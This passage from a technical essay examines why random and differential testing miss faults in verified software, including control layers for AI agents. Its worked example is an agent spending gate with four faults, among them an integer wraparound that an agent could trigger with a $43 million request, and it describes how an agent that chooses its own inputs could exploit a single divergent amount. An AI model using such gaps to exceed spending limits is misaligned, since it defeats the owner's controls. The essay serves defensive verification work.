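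Random testing is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), a test compared a control layer for AI with its proved specification and found a defect within 188 inputs. Later runs showed no disagreement on more than 70,000 inputs, which by the rule of three puts the divergence rate below about 1 in 23,000. This is weaker evidence than the seL4 team's proof of refinement for every input, and the paper is wrong to call them the same standard of evidence.

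### Differences outside the comparison

Two programs can pass the same test and still differ in something the test doesn't compare. ARYA's comparison of its two kernels, for example, ignored expiry times. Tests also often ignore running time, which can reveal a secret key. Philipp used two tools to look for such leaks and accepted the code only if they found none.

Code that runs after the verified part can also produce a wrong answer. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents building proof checkers, warns that "a verified checker that prints the wrong verdict is unverified". For the spending gate, a test should therefore compare the final reply, the stored total and the payment provider's records.

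Parsing can go wrong before the verified code receives anything. Verdi separated commands with line breaks but didn't distinguish them from line breaks inside a client's data, so a client could hide a second command inside the first, and the verified code would correctly execute both. A test that starts after the parser can't reveal this. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* recommends that whenever two trusted components read the same text, developers test them against each other. For the gate, the test would send one raw message to both the gate and the payment provider's test system and check that both read the same amount and payee.

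Tests can also miss a bug that appears only in an untested configuration. Bhargavan made a mistake when writing replacement code for machines that lack a certain processor feature. The test machines had the feature, so the tests never ran that code. An operator should run the comparison on every combination of processor, build options and settings that it deploys.

### Timing and long runs

Some bugs appear only when a crash or another thread interrupts the program at a particular moment. Verdi's server replaced its saved copy of the data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Tests that crash the program after each step would catch this. A team can use Loom or TLC to check for interference between threads.

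Other bugs appear only after many requests. If a Verdi server went offline and missed about 200 requests, it crashed because the message that brought it up to date was too large for its buffer. After about 2,500 missed requests, the message was too large to send, and the sending server stopped responding to clients. The developers dealt with both problems, but more than 500,000 missed requests still crashed the sender because a function ran out of memory. A tool had generated that function from verified code, but the proof didn't cover memory use. SoundGate's random test sequences, which average 60 operations, would be far too short to reach states like these.

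Some bugs take only two calls to trigger. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that reads data in chunks. Its programmer limited each read to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. With 64 bytes of data, a first read of 40 bytes works, but a second read of 40 goes 16 bytes past the end. A test program that reads only once never crashes, so a proof that it never crashes is valid but misses the bug.

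*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a bug of this type in a Rust version of Microsoft's SymCrypt library. A hash function gave correct output when a program requested it all at once, but could give some wrong bytes when the program requested it in several parts. A proof revealed the bug, and so did differential testing by the SymCrypt team. Either method can find such bugs if it covers sequences of calls. To cover sequences of any length, a proof needs an invariant that every call preserves, as in forward simulation.

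### Errors that both programs share

In the 1980s, some engineers argued that having two separately written programs would make testing much less work, because testers could accept any output on which both programs agreed without working out the correct answer. This works only if the programs rarely produce the same wrong output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

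Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After the programs passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07 percent.

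If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They actually did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

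Avizienis and others, who had promoted running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote, objected to the experiment. They argued that the students had worked without strict development rules and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own experiment, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the other experiment hadn't tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults look unrelated. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which were written with a method close to the one their critics recommended. One of the critics took part, and the study also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, a result that is hard to attribute to careless student work.

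In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting groups of three programs failed on 0.004 percent of inputs on average, far less than single programs. Based on the published failure counts, the rate would have been only about 0.0001 percent if the programs had failed independently.

Programs written by AI coding agents also share mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that agents wrote in Python, Rust and Pascal. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

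Programs written in different languages often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of such programs where both had failed at least once, and in 81 pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting in groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

If one agent writes the model of a gate and another writes the code, their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because both may make the same mistake. Parity testing is weaker still when programmers copy the old program's logic into the new one. Catching shared errors requires an outside check, such as official test cases, comparison with an independent program like OpenSSH, or a review against the owner's original request. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, independent reviewers who looked for concrete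 counterexamples found errors in specifications and trusted code that the agents' own tests had missed.

### Four faulty spending gates

The chance that random tests will find a fault is easy to calculate for the spending gate. Each test gives the same amount to the model and to the faulty gate, with the same total already spent, and compares their verdicts. If a fraction *p* of the inputs reveals the fault, the chance of finding it in *n* tests is

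1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

Suppose a programmer stores the total in an unsigned 32-bit integer, which wraps round to 0 at 2³², or 4,294,967,296. Once the full limit of 50,000 cents has been spent, the model refuses every payment above 0. The faulty gate allows the 50,000 largest amounts, because they make the sum wrap round to a number below the limit. If the generator picks 32-bit amounts uniformly, each test has a probability *p* = 50,000/2³², or about 1 in 86,000, of finding the fault. Running 10,000 tests gives an 11 percent chance of finding it, and a million tests are almost certain to.

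But a tester might reasonably test only amounts up to 100,000 cents, since real payments should never be larger, and then no number of tests would find the fault. Tests that all start with nothing spent would also miss it, because adding a single 32-bit amount to 0 can't wrap.

If the agent requests 4,294,917,296 cents (about $43 million), the gate's total becomes 0, and the agent can spend another $500 even if the payment provider rejects the large charge, as it presumably would. A team can catch this fault by checking the code with a solver that uses 32-bit arithmetic, or simply by testing the largest amount when some money has already been spent.

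If the programmer writes < instead of ≤, the gate refuses a payment that would bring the total to exactly $500. For any given total, only one amount reveals the mistake, such as 30,000 cents when 20,000 have already gone out. A uniformly random 32-bit amount has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being that amount, so a million tests have only a 0.02 percent chance of finding the bug. With amounts from 0 to 100,000, the smaller range that hides the wraparound, a million tests are almost certain to find it.

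This gate is too strict, so a proof that spending stays within the limit would still succeed. If the gate allowed one cent too much, the bug would be just as hard to find by random testing, but the proof would fail. Testing one cent below the limit, at the limit and one cent above it catches both mistakes.

The next gate has the race that Khan reproduced, because it reads the total for its check and writes the new total later. Suppose nothing has been spent and two payments of 30,000 cents arrive together. Both pass the check, so 60,000 cents go out. If each payment then writes 30,000 as the new total, the gate will allow another 20,000, for a total of 80,000 cents.

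Tests that send requests one at a time will never find this race. Sending them together can expose it, but only if the timing is right. If the gap between check and write lasts a millisecond and two requests arrive at random moments within the same second, they collide in about 0.2 percent of runs, so a thousand runs have an 86 percent chance of at least one collision. A tool that tries every order of the steps needs only six runs, because each of the two payments has just two steps, a check and a write. Four of those six orders overspend.

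Suppose the owner wanted to ban payments to companies not on an approved list, but nobody put this rule in the model or the code. The two agree on every payment, so differential testing can't find the omission, and neither can a proof about the model. Someone who didn't write the model could catch it by asking the owner for examples of forbidden payments and trying them.

| Fault | Test amounts | Found in 10,000 tests | Found in a million tests |
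|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit wraparound, 50,000 spent | any 32-bit number | 11% | over 99.99% |
| 32-bit wraparound, 50,000 spent | 0 to 100,000 | never | never |
| < instead of ≤ | any 32-bit number | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| < instead of ≤ | 0 to 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| Two payments at once, tested one at a time | any | never | never |
| Rule missing from model and code | any | never | never |

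### An agent that chooses its inputs

If a million random tests find no divergence, then by the rule of three the divergence rate is below 3 in a million for inputs that the generator picks. At that rate, up to about 12,900 of all 32-bit amounts could still give the wrong verdict. An agent needs only one of them, and it can send that amount every time. If it can read the gate's source code, it may find the amount without trial and error.

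Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need, even without an attacker. They also argue that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates, so adding a second program doesn't solve the problem.

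An attacker can also make independent programs fail together. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program make Lean's proof-checking kernel accept a false theorem (Lean, 2026). Nanoda, a separately written checker, didn't have that bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in Nanoda. According to Openwall (2026), both checkers had accepted a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. If each bug affected one random proof in a million and the failures were independent, both checkers would fail together on one random proof in a trillion, but an attacker who knows both bugs can trigger them together on the first try.

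Testers can choose their inputs too, and deliberately searching for bad ones tests a gate better than adding more random inputs. Trail of Bits found the mismatch in Lean's string function while trying out a new code-review method with GPT-5.6. The researchers then used the two conflicting answers to make Lean accept a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A failed search, however, doesn't prove that no bad input exists.

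For a gate this simple, an operator can cover every amount. The gate should refuse any amount above 50,000 before it does any arithmetic. That leaves 50,001 possible totals and 50,001 possible amounts, or about 2.5 billion combinations, and an ordinary computer can compare the gate with the model on all of them. As long as the verdict depends only on the total and the amount, an agent that sends one payment at a time then has no amount left to exploit.
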